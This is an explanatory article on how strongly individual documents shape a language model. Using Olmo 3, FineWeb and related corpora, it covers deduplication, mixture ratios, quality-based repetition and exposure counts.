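# The effective training weight of documents in a language-model corpus

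## Documents collected, sampled and learned from

The effective weight of a document in a language-model corpus is how strongly it influences the finished model. A language model is a computer program that predicts text, and its corpus is the collection of web pages, scientific papers, code and other documents it learned from. Two documents in the same corpus can differ widely in effective weight, for reasons that a list of the corpus's documents does not show. The developers may have discarded one before training and repeated the other seven times, or used one early in training and the other in the last days.

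People still draw conclusions about a model from the contents of its corpus. A reader who finds thousands of medical papers in a corpus will expect the model to know some medicine. Another, who finds thousands of stories about machines that deceive their makers, may worry that the model has picked up an attitude, or even an aim, from them. Either may be right, but both assume that the model was trained on some quantity of that text and learned from it. The contents of a corpus are good evidence about a model only when combined with their effective training weights.

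Checking that assumption requires records that most developers don't publish. *OLMo* (2024), which introduced the first in a series of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, reports that developers often withhold their pretraining data even when they release the model. Ai2's later Olmo 3, released in November 2025 in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, is one exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the data for every stage of training, and Ai2 has released that data along with the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

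### How a model learns from text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers measure corpora in tokens, and the average document in the collection behind Olmo 3's first training stage has about 930. The model consists of billions of numbers called parameters, and training is the process of adjusting them.

During pretraining, the long first stage, the task is always to predict the next token from the tokens before it. A Waterloo NLP lecture gives the example "The cat sat on the", after which a model might assign a probability of 0.5 to "mat", 0.3 to "bench" and 0.01 to "dog". Nobody has to label the documents, because they already contain the right answer. The usual measure of error, cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if the document continues with "mat" and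 4.61 if it continues with "dog". A surprising token therefore produces a larger loss and usually a larger correction, while text that the model already predicts well changes it little.

Corrections from one passage at a time would make the parameters fluctuate. So, as Wollowski (2024) explains in *Large Language Models*, the training program averages the errors over a batch of passages and then adjusts the parameters once. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) gives the rule for this adjustment, a gradient step:

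θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η ∇L(θₜ₋₁, Bₜ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, t for the step number and Bₜ for the batch at that step. L is the average loss on the batch, and its gradient, ∇L, points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The learning rate η sets how far the step goes in the opposite direction. In practice developers use a refinement of this rule that rescales the step for each parameter. A textbook chapter published by Manning treats one such refinement, AdamW, as the conventional choice.

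One document has very little effect in a single training step. Each pretraining batch for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 held 1,024 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 8.4 million tokens, and pretraining took roughly 656,000 steps of one batch each. An average document made up about one nine-thousandth of a batch. The learning rate rose from zero to 6 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 steps and had fallen to about a tenth of that peak by the end of pretraining.

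Ai2 then ran two shorter stages of next-token prediction. Midtraining used selected data and lowered the learning rate to zero, and an extension stage used long documents so that the model could take in up to about 65,000 tokens at once. Post-training then turned the text predictor into an assistant. Ai2 fine-tuned the model on example answers, tuned it on pairs of better and worse answers, and applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward strengthens the attempts that succeed. In that last step the model learns largely from its own output, which no list of collected documents includes. The International AI Safety Report 2026, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, found that efforts to improve AI capabilities are shifting towards post-training. A pretraining corpus alone may therefore explain less about a recent assistant than it did about older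 models.

### Pool, mix and stream

"Training data" can mean at least four things. The document pool is everything the developers collected for training. The training mix is the set of tokens they draw from the pool for one stage, dropping some documents and repeating others. The training stream is the ordered sequence of batches that passed through the model. The fourth is whatever the final model retains from the stream. It is the only one that is not a collection of text, and it is what most people who search a corpus want to know about.

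For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the figures that Ettinger and colleagues report are these:

| Stage | Pool (tokens) | Mix (tokens) | Tokens in the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.31 trillion | 5.93 trillion | 5.5 trillion |
| Midtraining | 2.19 trillion | 100 billion | 100 billion in each of two parallel runs |
| Long-context extension | 639 billion | 100 billion, about two-thirds of it from the midtraining mix | 100 billion |

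Ai2 itself has used the name Dolma 3 for both the pool of collected documents and the mix sampled from it. Its release announcement, which Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, describes Dolma 3 as a corpus of about 9.3 trillion tokens. In a newsletter a month later, Ai2 (2025) calls it a 5.9-trillion-token dataset and says that every size of Olmo 3 trained on it. The larger figure is the size of the pool and the smaller is the size of the mix, though the 32-billion-parameter model did not train on the whole mix. Ai2's download pages distinguish the pool from the training data more clearly. The page for *Dolma 3 Pool* begins by warning that the pool predates the mixing, and it directs anyone who wants the models' training data elsewhere. In its notes on the whole collection, Ai2 describes the pools as data "considered" for training and the midtraining and long-context mixes as data "used".

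Most of the pool's web pages were left out of the pretraining mix. The pool has 9.67 billion web documents and the mix has 3.15 billion, so at least two-thirds were dropped. The fraction could be higher, because the count for the mix evidently includes repeats. The number of code documents rises from 167 million in the pool to 526 million in the mix, which could hardly happen otherwise. If a search of the pool finds 300 web pages on some subject, and those pages are typical, no more than about 100 of them were in the mix. They may well not be typical, since Ai2 favoured pages that an automatic classifier rated highly. The true number could be close to zero for scrappy forum posts and close to 300 for polished articles.

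The losses between mix and stream are smaller, at least for Olmo 3. Ai2 planned the 32-billion-parameter model's pretraining as a single pass over 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped it at 5.5 trillion. About 7% of the mix, some 51,000 batches, never entered the stream at that stage. If the order was random, a document that occurs once in the mix had a 7% chance of being in the missing part. For a document with two copies, the chance that both were in the missing part was about 0.5%. Some of the missing text may also have appeared in midtraining, which drew again on the best-rated web pages. So 7% is an upper limit on the share of the mix that was never used in training in any form.

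The gap between the data published and the data trained on can be much wider. Ai2's *Bolmo Mix*, published as "data used to train" the Bolmo models, holds 172.7 billion tokens. The models, which read text as bytes, trained on only about 39.3 billion of them, less than a quarter of the mix.

Anyone who wants to search the larger Olmo 3 model's training data also has to pick the right release. The pool page points to the 6-trillion-token mix for both sizes of model, while the European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry lists a separate 5.5-trillion-token mix for the larger one. The released mixes are reconstructions of what the training runs sampled, as Ettinger and colleagues say in a footnote. A document counts as included if it contributed at least one token.

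Models are commonly trained on only parts of documents. For most of its training, Olmo 3 used the standard method of joining documents end to end and cutting the result into sequences of fixed length, regardless of where each document began or ended. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes a more selective procedure for DeepMind's older model Gopher. The program picked a document at random from one of the sources and took an extract of at most 30,720 bytes. It joined ten such extracts, cut them into sequences of 2,048 tokens and discarded any shorter piece left over. Then it sampled sequences from each source at a set rate, shuffled them and formed batches. One draw from a book of a million bytes covered about 3% of the text, so a catalogue can correctly list a book even though the model may never have been trained on most of its pages.

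Unlike the pool and the mix, the stream also has an order. Most developers randomise it, according to *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well models predict text from many sources. *Paloma* also notes that reproducing a stream requires the same tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) and sequence length as well as the same random seed, because sequences are made by joining documents. The *SwaFlow* (2026) models train on the same Dolma 3 Mix as Olmo 3 but on a different stream, with a different tokeniser and an order that the code computes from a seed. Anyone can recover the list of documents that went into a given step or checkpoint of these models.

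The order of documents matters more when sources are spread unevenly through training. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters predicted English worse when they trained first on other material, such as code, mathematics or other languages, than when they trained first on English. Those experiments kept the sources in separate blocks, and two random shuffles of the same mix should differ far less in their effect.

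### Exposure count, effective weight and influence

The exposure count of a document or passage is the number of times it appears in the training stream. With a complete record of the stream, one could look it up. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* describes when an exposure happens using econometric notation for the timing of a treatment. The step at which a batch enters training is g, and text that never enters has g = ∞. Olmo 3's missing 7% has g = ∞ for the pretraining stage, even though every document in it is on the list for the full mix.

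Effective weight also takes in when the appearances fell and whether the document's tokens counted towards the loss, since developers can exclude some tokens from it. The formula for a gradient step suggests a crude first estimate. If kₜ of a document's tokens count towards the loss at step t, out of Nₜ such tokens in the whole batch, then the document's total push on the parameters is roughly proportional to

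Σₜ ηₜ kₜ / Nₜ

with the sum running over all the steps in which the document appears. The estimate has its uses. The larger Olmo 3 model had twice the peak learning rate of the smaller one, which looks as if each document should have pushed twice as hard, but its batches were also twice as large, and the two differences cancel.

The sum is a poor measure of what lasts, though. It would count a document near the end of the larger model's pretraining about a tenth as much as the same document near the start, because the learning rate had dropped that far. Ettinger and colleagues assumed nearly the opposite and concentrated on removing test questions from the late stages of training, citing earlier studies in which models memorised text most strongly near the end. The sum leaves out any change that later steps make to the effects of earlier ones. It also treats every token as equally instructive,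 although a passage the model can already predict produces hardly any gradient.

Influence is a comparison between two models: the one that exists, and the one that would have resulted if the developers had left out a document or a group of documents D. For some measured behaviour f, such as a test score,

influence of D on f = f(model trained with D) − f(model trained without D)

A document can have a sizable effective weight and almost no influence. If a corpus gives the boiling point of water in ten thousand places, removing one of them will have no detectable effect, but removing all ten thousand might. Influence also depends on the choice of f, since a document that doesn't affect a model's arithmetic may still affect its prose.

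Ettinger and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on groups of documents. They had found questions from standard tests, and in some cases entire test sets, in their midtraining data, so they trained one model on 100 billion tokens with the leaked material and a matching model without it. Removing the leaked material substantially lowered scores on some tests, including DROP and SQuAD, which measure reading comprehension. But the model trained without it did better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that had leaked completely. A corpus search would have correctly found all of GSM8K in the data, but it would have been wrong to predict an inflated score from that result.

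The developers of Marin, another open model, attribute this to the leaked problems being in a different format from the test. That is plausible, but it leaves open whether the model had memorised the problems and could have reproduced them in their original format. The lower scores on other tests don't measure only the loss of memorised answers, because the clean-up also removed legitimate practice material. This included more than 60,000 training examples for DROP, and their removal may explain some of the decline on that test.

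## Deduplication and what counts as a copy

A search of Olmo 3's document pool counts only what remained after Ai2 removed three-quarters of the filtered web documents as copies. The web documents came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots taken repeatedly over time, so a page that stays online for years can appear in dozens of them. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots. Filters for spam, length, language and other criteria reduced these to 38.7 billion, and deduplication, the removal of copies, left 9.7 billion. In the resulting pool, a text that once had 1,000 copies may appear only once, the same as a text that was never copied.

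### Exact, fuzzy and substring deduplication

Ai2 removed copies from the web data in three steps:

| Step | What it removes | Documents before | Documents after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Documents with identical text | 38.7 billion | 12.8 billion |
| Fuzzy | Documents that nearly match another | 12.8 billion | 9.8 billion |
| Substring | Repeated passages of 500 bytes or more | 9.8 billion | 9.7 billion |

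(The appendix to the Olmo 3 report gives slightly different figures, such as 12.7 billion documents after the first step.)

For exact deduplication, a program computes a hash of each document, a 128-bit number derived from the whole text. Identical texts have identical hashes, so the program can find copies without comparing documents pair by pair. If even one comma differs, the hashes differ and the program misses the copy. Ai2 first compared documents within each snapshot, which removed 24% of the 38.7 billion documents, and then across all snapshots, which removed another 43%. Ai2 therefore found most of the exact copies only by comparing different snapshots, and many were presumably the same page visited again.

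Fuzzy deduplication finds documents that differ slightly, such as one article on two websites with different headers. The usual method, MinHash, treats a document as a set of overlapping five-word sequences. It defines the similarity s of two documents as the number of sequences they share, divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two together. Calculating s for every pair among billions of documents would take far too long, so MinHash estimates it. A hash function assigns each sequence an effectively random number, and the program keeps the smallest number for each document. The smallest number across both documents is equally likely to come from any of their sequences, so the two documents have the same minimum with probability s.

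FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token web corpus from the company Hugging Face, is a well-documented example. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, repeated this calculation with 112 hash functions and sorted the results into 14 buckets of eight. Two documents match if all eight minimums agree in at least one bucket, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

This comes to 56% for documents that are 70% similar, 77% at 75% similarity and 98.8% at 85%. For Olmo 3's web pages, Ai2 used 26 buckets of 11 and sequences of tokens instead of words. The same formula gives about 40% at 70% similarity and 90% at 80%. There is no sharp line between a copy and a different document, and two corpora described as deduplicated can differ in how similar documents must be to count as copies.

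The program then groups matching documents into clusters. If documents A and B both match C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and B don't match each other. FineWeb keeps one document per cluster at random. Ai2 checked its clusters by calculating the actual similarity of every pair in those with fewer than 500 documents and applying a stricter MinHash to larger ones, then kept the most recently crawled version. With either method, the web address of the remaining copy is partly accidental. A search for a newspaper's articles by domain name could miss one that the model trained on, because the remaining copy came from another site.

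Large corpora also keep many near-copies, because developers often split the data into parts, called shards, and deduplicate each separately. Ai2 ran exact deduplication on the whole web corpus at once but ran fuzzy deduplication separately on 32 shards. If it assigned documents to shards at random, a pair of near-copies had only a 1-in-32 chance of landing in the same one. A group of ten near-copies would be reduced to about nine, and a group of 1,000 to 32, whereas 1,000 identical copies would be reduced to one.

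There is direct evidence that deduplicating a corpus in shards leaves duplicates behind. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which built the DCLM corpus, ran MinHash over whole corpora that had already been deduplicated. It had reconstructed an earlier web corpus, RefinedWeb, by processing it in 16 shards, and 45% of the documents in that version could still be removed as duplicates. The official RefinedWeb, apparently processed in one piece, had essentially none. *Zyda-2* (2024) found a cluster of nearly a million duplicates in DCLM, apparently advertisements.

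Substring deduplication looks for repeated passages inside documents that are otherwise different. It uses a suffix array, which sorts every position in the text alphabetically by the text that follows it and so places repeated passages next to each other. Ai2 looked for repeated stretches of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 English words. It also removed short unrepeated fragments enclosed by such stretches if the stretches made up at least 80% of the whole span. This step removed 14% of the text but only about 1% of the documents, so document counts barely reflect it. A long agency paragraph that appears in 300 news articles could be removed from most of them while the articles stay in the pool. A famous sentence would usually remain in every document because it is too short to be matched.

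The Olmo 3 report is inconsistent about how much of a repeated passage remains. Its main text describes keeping at least one occurrence, while its appendix describes removing all occurrences of repeated 500-byte sequences, except in spans it handles separately. This leaves unclear whether the model ever saw a particular licence or prayer that was repeated in the corpus.

Copies can also remain because developers commonly deduplicate each source separately. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) points out that this can't remove duplicates across sources. For example, Olmo 3's mathematical web pages come from FineMath, a separately processed selection from Common Crawl, so the same page may well be in the pool twice, once as mathematics and once as ordinary web text.

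### Which texts gain weight

Deduplication changes the weight of every document that remains. Olmo 3's three steps cut the number of web documents by a factor of four, so a page without copies makes up four times its former share of the web documents. A page with 1,000 exact copies falls to 1/250 of its former share. In a training run of fixed length that draws evenly from the pool, the number of times the model is expected to see each page would change in the same proportions. Whether this improves the model depends on what kinds of pages have no copies.

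Penedo and colleagues expected that removing duplicates across all 96 of FineWeb's snapshots would help. Working from the newest snapshot to the oldest, they cut about 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion. But a 1.71-billion-parameter model trained on 350 billion of the remaining tokens scored little better than one trained on data that had not been deduplicated. When they deduplicated each snapshot separately, they kept 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on 350 billion of those did clearly better.

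To see what had gone wrong, they trained two models on text from one 2013 snapshot. One used the 31 billion tokens that had survived global deduplication. The other used 171 billion tokens of text that global deduplication had discarded, after removing duplicates within that text. The discarded text produced the better model. The surviving text contained more advertisements, incoherent lists of keywords and badly formatted pages. That makes sense because they deduplicated in an order that kept a 2013 page only if nothing similar appeared in any later snapshot, and good pages tend to stay online.

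But the good pages were still in the corpus, each as a single copy from a later snapshot. The two versions of FineWeb must have contained much the same distinct texts and differed mainly in how heavily each text counted, so the experiment was close to a pure test of weighting. Deduplicating by snapshot weights a page roughly by the number of snapshots in which it appears, and for FineWeb this worked better than counting every page once. Penedo and colleagues also tried gentler ways of removing the remaining copies, such as keeping one document per web address or deleting repeated lines, but all of them made the models worse.

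The result may not hold for much longer runs. Penedo and colleagues simulated an extreme case with 100 identical snapshots totalling 20 trillion tokens. A sample of 350 billion tokens from that corpus would contain each page 1.75 times on average, while a full pass would contain it 100 times. Their comparison therefore tested mild repetition and did not measure the harm from repeating a text dozens of times.

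It also does not carry over to every subset of the data. *Primus* (2025), which built a collection for training cybersecurity models, selected 1.21 billion tokens of relevant text from FineWeb and found that only 0.23 billion remained after deduplication. A model further trained on the deduplicated text answered cybersecurity questions significantly better than one trained on an equally large random sample with the copies left in. One possible reason is that the selection had already removed most of the junk, so there was little for deduplication to give more weight. About four-fifths of the selected tokens were duplicates, so a token count in FineWeb can greatly overstate variety.

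### Discarding the copy count or using it

A pipeline can remove copies and still record how many there were. The pipeline for FineWeb2, a corpus covering more than 1,000 languages, deduplicates each language globally and stores the original size of each cluster with the surviving document. It then repeats some documents according to that size, a step *FineWeb2* (2025) calls rehydration.

An earlier corpus, TxT360, used hand-set weights. According to *FineWeb2*, documents with 2 to 5 copies appeared three times, those with 6 to 100 five times, those with 101 to 1,000 eight times, and those with more than 1,000 ten times. *FineWeb2* objects that these thresholds depend on the size of the corpus, since a smaller corpus has smaller clusters of duplicates. It also objects that the largest weights go to the most-copied documents, which were generally of lower quality in its experiments.

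FineWeb2 sets its weights from the results of its quality filters. If the filters remove an unusually large share of documents with a given number of copies, that suggests documents copied that often are poor. In French and most of the other languages checked, the removal rate was high for documents with no copies, lower for those with a moderate number, and high again for the most-copied ones. Documents at the cluster size (number of copies) with the lowest removal rate get a weight of 10, meaning ten repetitions, those at any size with a worse-than-average rate get 1, and the rest fall in between. For example, if the filters remove 40% of all documents but only 20% at the cluster size with the lowest rate, a size with a 30% rate is halfway between, and linear interpolation would give its documents a weight of 5.5.

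Models trained on the rehydrated data generally did better, even in languages where deduplication alone had helped little or not at all. This fits the FineWeb result, because in both cases the pages that gain weight are those with a moderate number of copies.

Ettinger and colleagues knowingly discard copy counts, although they cite earlier work in which a higher count was a weak sign of quality. They reintroduce repetition later, based on a quality classifier. That seems reasonable, given that quality in FineWeb2 falls again among the most-copied pages. But it means that nobody can infer from an Olmo 3 document's exposure count how common the text was on the web.

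*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, takes a position between TxT360 and FineWeb2. Weights rise with cluster size but stop rising for very large clusters, which it regards as signs of spam or boilerplate. The treatment of one widely copied page thus varies a good deal:

| Corpus | What happens to a page found 1,000 times |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | One document in the pool if the copies are identical; then anything from no copies to about seven in the pretraining mix, depending on rated quality |
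| FineWeb | One copy for each snapshot that contains it, so up to 96 |
| TxT360 | Eight copies |
| FineWeb2, with rehydration | One to ten copies, depending on how the filters treated pages copied equally often |
| Fine PT-PT Web, with rehydration | More copies than a rarer page, up to a cap |

FineWeb2 and Fine PT-PT Web store the copy information alongside the text, and whoever trains a model decides whether to use it. A search of the released files returns a page once either way, but two models trained on the same download could differ tenfold in how often they saw that page.

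### Documents that share a meaning

None of these methods would recognise a translation as a copy, since it shares almost no word sequences with the original. They would also miss a thorough paraphrase. This matters if the model learns the same thing from both versions. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that a capable model does so much more than a weak one.

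Their evidence comes from comparing gradients. They took 1,000 educational web pages and made several altered versions of each by randomly changing characters, dropping about one word in twenty, capitalising every other letter, or translating the page into Chinese, French or German. For a range of models, they then measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of the original and altered versions. The similarity is 1 if both gradients push the model's parameters in the same direction and 0 if the directions are unrelated. They used pairs of unrelated English pages as the baseline.

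In the weaker models, several kinds of altered page were no closer to their originals than two unrelated English pages were to each other, and some were further away. Those models evidently responded mostly to surface features such as language or capital letters. In more capable models, the altered versions were consistently closer to their originals than unrelated pages were. This effect grew during training, and larger models reached a given level of it in fewer steps. A German translation of an article may therefore count only as more German text early in a model's training, but largely as another copy of the article later on.

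Kazdan and colleagues also converted about 190 million pages from a deduplicated educational corpus into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. They then measured how near each page was to its closest neighbour in samples of 10,000 to 100 million pages. Neighbours naturally get closer as a sample grows. They did so at a predictable rate up to about a million pages, but beyond ten million they got closer much faster than the trend from small samples implied. In a corpus of 44 million machine-written documents, neighbour distances departed from the trend at a sample size about ten times smaller.

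A close neighbour in this measurement may be a semantic duplicate, a near-copy that deduplication missed, or a different page on the same narrow subject. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that the embedding model is an imperfect measure of meaning. Still, the finding is a good reason not to estimate redundancy in a web-scale corpus from a small sample.

### Effective sample size

To describe the effect on training, Kazdan and colleagues imagine that each document expresses one of K equally common meanings. Two different documents with the same meaning have gradients with an average similarity of ρ (rho), after subtracting the direction common to all documents, and documents with different meanings have unrelated gradients. If the model trains on n documents, the average gradient is about as informative as it would be with this many independent ones:

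n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

The term (n − 1)/K is the number of other documents that one would expect to share a given document's meaning, and ρ is the extent to which each of them repeats it. Take 1,000 documents that express 100 meanings:

| ρ | Effective number of documents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 167 |
| 1 | 91 |

The rows differ only in how the model responds to the same files. A model that treats versions of a text as unrelated gets the full 1,000. One that treats them as identical gets slightly fewer than 100, because random drawing favours some meanings over others. As the number of documents grows, the total levels off at K/ρ.

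When meanings are not equally common, K becomes 1/Σw², where w is each meaning's share of the documents and Σw² is the chance that two documents drawn at random have the same meaning. K is very sensitive to large clusters. A corpus with 1,000 copies of one text and 1,000 unrelated single documents contains 1,001 distinct texts, but its K is about 4. A model could learn far more than four things from that corpus. K describes how much independent information goes into an average gradient at fixed parameters, and it is a poor estimate of how much the model eventually learns.

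Kazdan and colleagues lacked the resources to train models large enough to recognise semantic duplicates, so they used exact repeats as a stand-in. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on documents drawn at random with replacement from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. Even with small pools, small models did little or no worse than when trained on almost entirely fresh text, but the gap grew quickly with model size. Extrapolating from small models alone would therefore overestimate how well larger models do with a limited pool.

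These runs show that redundancy becomes harmful at scale, but the only evidence that capable models treat translations as redundant comes from the gradient measurements. An exact copy has the same gradient as its original in a model of any size. The larger models also trained on more text, as is standard, so they went through each pool more times, and the experiment does not cleanly separate model size from the number of repeats. Kazdan and colleagues call exact repeats a pessimistic, worst-case substitute.

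They also propose a way to estimate the pool size K when it is unknown. From the nearest-neighbour distances in a sample of N training documents, they infer the fraction q that have a partner with the same meaning, and calculate K ≈ (N − 1)/(−ln(1 − q)). If a tenth of 10,000 sampled documents have a partner, K is about 95,000. In their runs, loss predictions based on this estimate were off by 0.90% on average, against 0.77% with the true pool size. Applying the method to a real corpus would first require deciding how similar two documents with the same meaning normally look, which was easy in their runs because the repeats were exact.

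If the gradient results hold for larger models, the number of distinct documents in a corpus depends partly on the model that trains on it. Redundancy increases the effective weight of a message, though, because gradients that point in the same direction add up, while unrelated ones largely don't. Ten equally strong gradients with an average similarity of ρ have a combined length of √(10 + 90ρ) times that of one. This is about 3.2 times if they are unrelated, 7.4 if ρ is 0.5, and 10 if they are identical. Ten retellings of a story may therefore add less variety to a capable model's training than to a weak one's, but push the capable model more consistently towards what the retellings have in common.

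## Mixture ratios, upsampling and loss masking

Deduplication leaves roughly one copy of each document in the pool. Developers usually control how heavily they sample each source by setting a mixture ratio, the share of training tokens that come from that source. How often the model trains on a given document depends on this ratio, the size of the source and the length of the run.

### From a ratio to an exposure count

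The average exposure count of the documents in a source is

r = h × D_total / D_source

where h is the mixture ratio, D_total the number of tokens in the training run and D_source the number of tokens in the source. Suppose a 5-billion-token collection of court opinions gets 1% of a 6-trillion-token run. The run takes 60 billion tokens from it, so an average opinion appears 12 times. With the same 1%, a 600-billion-token source would supply a tenth of its text once and the rest not at all.

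Since r is an average, individual documents can appear more or fewer times. If the training program goes through a source in order and starts again at the end, r = 2.4 means that 60% of the documents appear twice and 40% three times. If it draws documents at random with replacement, about 9% never appear and about 4% appear six times or more.

OpenAI published a table of such figures in 2020 for GPT-3, which trained on 300 billion tokens. Filtered Common Crawl text, with 410 billion tokens, had a ratio of 60% and an average exposure count of 0.44. Wikipedia, with 3 billion tokens, had a ratio of 3% and an exposure count of 3.4. (The formula gives 3.0 because the published inputs are rounded.) Common Crawl supplied twenty times as many training tokens as Wikipedia, but a Wikipedia passage appeared nearly eight times as often as a Common Crawl passage.

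The same calculation for Olmo 3's pretraining mix, using the token counts that Ettinger and colleagues report, gives:

| Source | Pool (billion tokens) | Mix (billion tokens) | Mixture ratio | Average copies in the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8,140 | 4,510 | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Scientific PDFs | 972 | 805 | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 | 409 | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 | 152 | 2.6% | 4.5 |
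| arXiv papers | 21.4 | 50.8 | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 | 2.51 | 0.04% | 0.68 |

For the 32-billion-parameter model, whose training stopped early, the expected counts are about 7% lower. The mathematical pages have a small mixture ratio, but each appears about eight times as often as an ordinary web page. Wikipedia was one of the most repeated sources in GPT-3's training but gets less than one pass here. Its content also enters Olmo 3's midtraining mix through 3 billion tokens of questions and answers that another model wrote from Wikipedia passages.

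A given mixture ratio also corresponds to fewer passes over a dataset in a short training stage than in a long one. CraneMath, a 5.62-billion-token set of rewritten mathematical pages, made up 5.6% of Olmo 3's midtraining mix with a single pass. A single pass during pretraining would have made up about 0.1% of the mix.

Developers using OLMo-core, Ai2's training library, must state most of these quantities. According to its *Data Mixing* guide, they give each source a target ratio and can also limit how many times it repeats and how much of it the run uses. In one of the guide's examples, a source must supply 30% of a billion tokens and may repeat up to 1.5 times, so it needs at least 200 million tokens of its own. If a source is too small for its ratio and the developer hasn't allowed repetition, the program stops with an error. Anyone with these settings and the source sizes could calculate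 average exposure counts without access to the stream.

### How developers choose the ratios

Developers once set ratios largely by hand. A common method now is to train many small proxy models on different mixtures and use their results to predict which mixture would suit the large model. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray et al., 2026) describes the version that Ai2 developed for Olmo 3. It sets the ratios between domains, which can be whole sources, topics within a source or programming languages.

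The first step is to train a "swarm" of 30-million-parameter models on 3 billion tokens each, with mixtures drawn at random around the domains' natural proportions. Chen and colleagues recommend at least 3(m + 1) models for m domains, or 75 for 24 topics. They test each model on 52 tasks in mathematics, code and question answering, and score it in bits per byte, which measures how poorly it predicts the correct answer.

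Next they fit a formula to the scores for each task i:

f̂ᵢ(p) = cᵢ + exp(Aᵢ · p)

Here p is the list of mixture ratios, and the regression estimates the constant cᵢ and one coefficient in Aᵢ for each domain. A lower coefficient means that shifting tokens towards that domain improves the predicted score. Finally, a solver looks for the mixture with the best average prediction, with a mild penalty for departing from the natural proportions. It must also satisfy a limit for every domain j:

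pⱼ ≤ k Nⱼ / R

Nⱼ is the number of tokens in the domain, R is the length of the planned run and k is the maximum number of repeats. This is the exposure formula rearranged, with r capped at k. The six earlier methods that Chen and colleagues compare with theirs had no such limit.

The limit changes the result considerably. As Chen and colleagues raised k from 2 to infinity, the weight on software development kept growing and the weight on literature shrank. Literature therefore received part of its weight under a tight limit because the solver had run out of text with a higher predicted benefit. A high ratio doesn't always mean that the developers thought a subject especially valuable.

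The reliability of small proxy models depends on their size. Across different mixtures, the rank correlation with the scores of billion-parameter models was about 0.90 for 30-million-parameter proxies, but only 0.73 for one-million-parameter proxies.

For Olmo 3 itself, Ettinger and colleagues used about five proxies per domain and avoided repeating any domain more than roughly four to seven times. They chose the mixture in three rounds, because some of the data arrived late:

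1. They optimised the weights of 24 web topics and of the main sources. Their own web pool wasn't ready, so they used an existing corpus, DCLM-Baseline, and expected the preferences to carry over.
2. They optimised the mix of programming languages, holding web text at 75% and code at 25% for the experiment.
3. They added the scientific PDFs, also divided into 24 topics.

In each later round, Chen and colleagues froze the earlier mixture and treated it as a single domain, so they needed fewer new proxies. In a test with five successive changes to the data, they found that this kept 95% of the benefit of starting again each time, with 74% fewer proxy runs.

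The resulting web mixture gives much more weight to science, mathematics, technology and software development than the pool does. It also favours Python over Java and Markdown. A billion-parameter model trained on this mixture improved by 0.056 bits per byte on average over one trained on the natural proportions. It did worse on 13 of 54 tasks, though never by more than 0.035.

The weights also depend on which tests the developers choose. Ettinger and colleagues made separate mixtures for question answering, mathematics and code and compared them with the final one:

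| Mixture | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 1.017 | 0.719 | 0.592 |
| Tuned for question answering | 0.972 | 0.643 | 0.535 |
| Tuned for mathematics | 0.979 | 0.586 | 0.497 |
| Tuned for code | 0.986 | 0.619 | 0.481 |
| Final | 0.995 | 0.617 | 0.489 |

All four tuned mixtures scored better, in bits per byte, than the pool's natural proportions on every group of tests. But there is little reason to give a high ratio to a subject that improves none of these scores, even if it is very important to someone studying the model's opinions or behaviour.

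### Repetition by quality

A topic's ratio is still an average over good and bad pages. Ettinger and colleagues divided each web topic into 20 bands by quality-classifier score, giving 480 groups, and repeated the higher-scoring bands more often. They trained the classifier to distinguish chatbot conversations, instruction data and popular explanations from general web text, so a high score partly reflects how much a page resembles a helpful answer.

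For each topic they fitted a curve that gives the number of copies at each quality percentile x, written as a fraction from 0 to 1:

f(x) = 0 if x < a
f(x) = C(x − a)ᵖ e^(λ(x − a)) if x ≥ a

Setting a to 0.40 discards the bottom 40% of every topic. The area under the curve must equal Z/X, where Z is the number of tokens wanted from the topic and X is the number available. The curve's average height over the top 5% may not exceed 7, a limit found by experiment. A search over p, λ and C then finds a curve that meets these conditions, and each band gets the curve's average height over its range.

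Many different curves satisfy the conditions. The table shows two curves of this form. Both have λ = 0 and take 0.55 tokens for each token available, which is the overall rate for Olmo 3's web pages. These two are illustrations, and the fitted curves vary by topic.

| Quality percentile | Copies, steep curve (p = 10.5) | Copies, gentle curve (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 95–100 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| 90–95 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
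| 85–90 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 80–85 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 40–80 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| 0–40 | 0 | 0 |

A page at the 70th percentile would almost certainly be missing from the first mixture but would have a fair chance of being in the second. A topic's average of 0.55 copies is therefore a poor estimate for any one page. The 300 pages in the earlier pool-search example could account for up to 2,100 exposures if all are in a top band at the limit.

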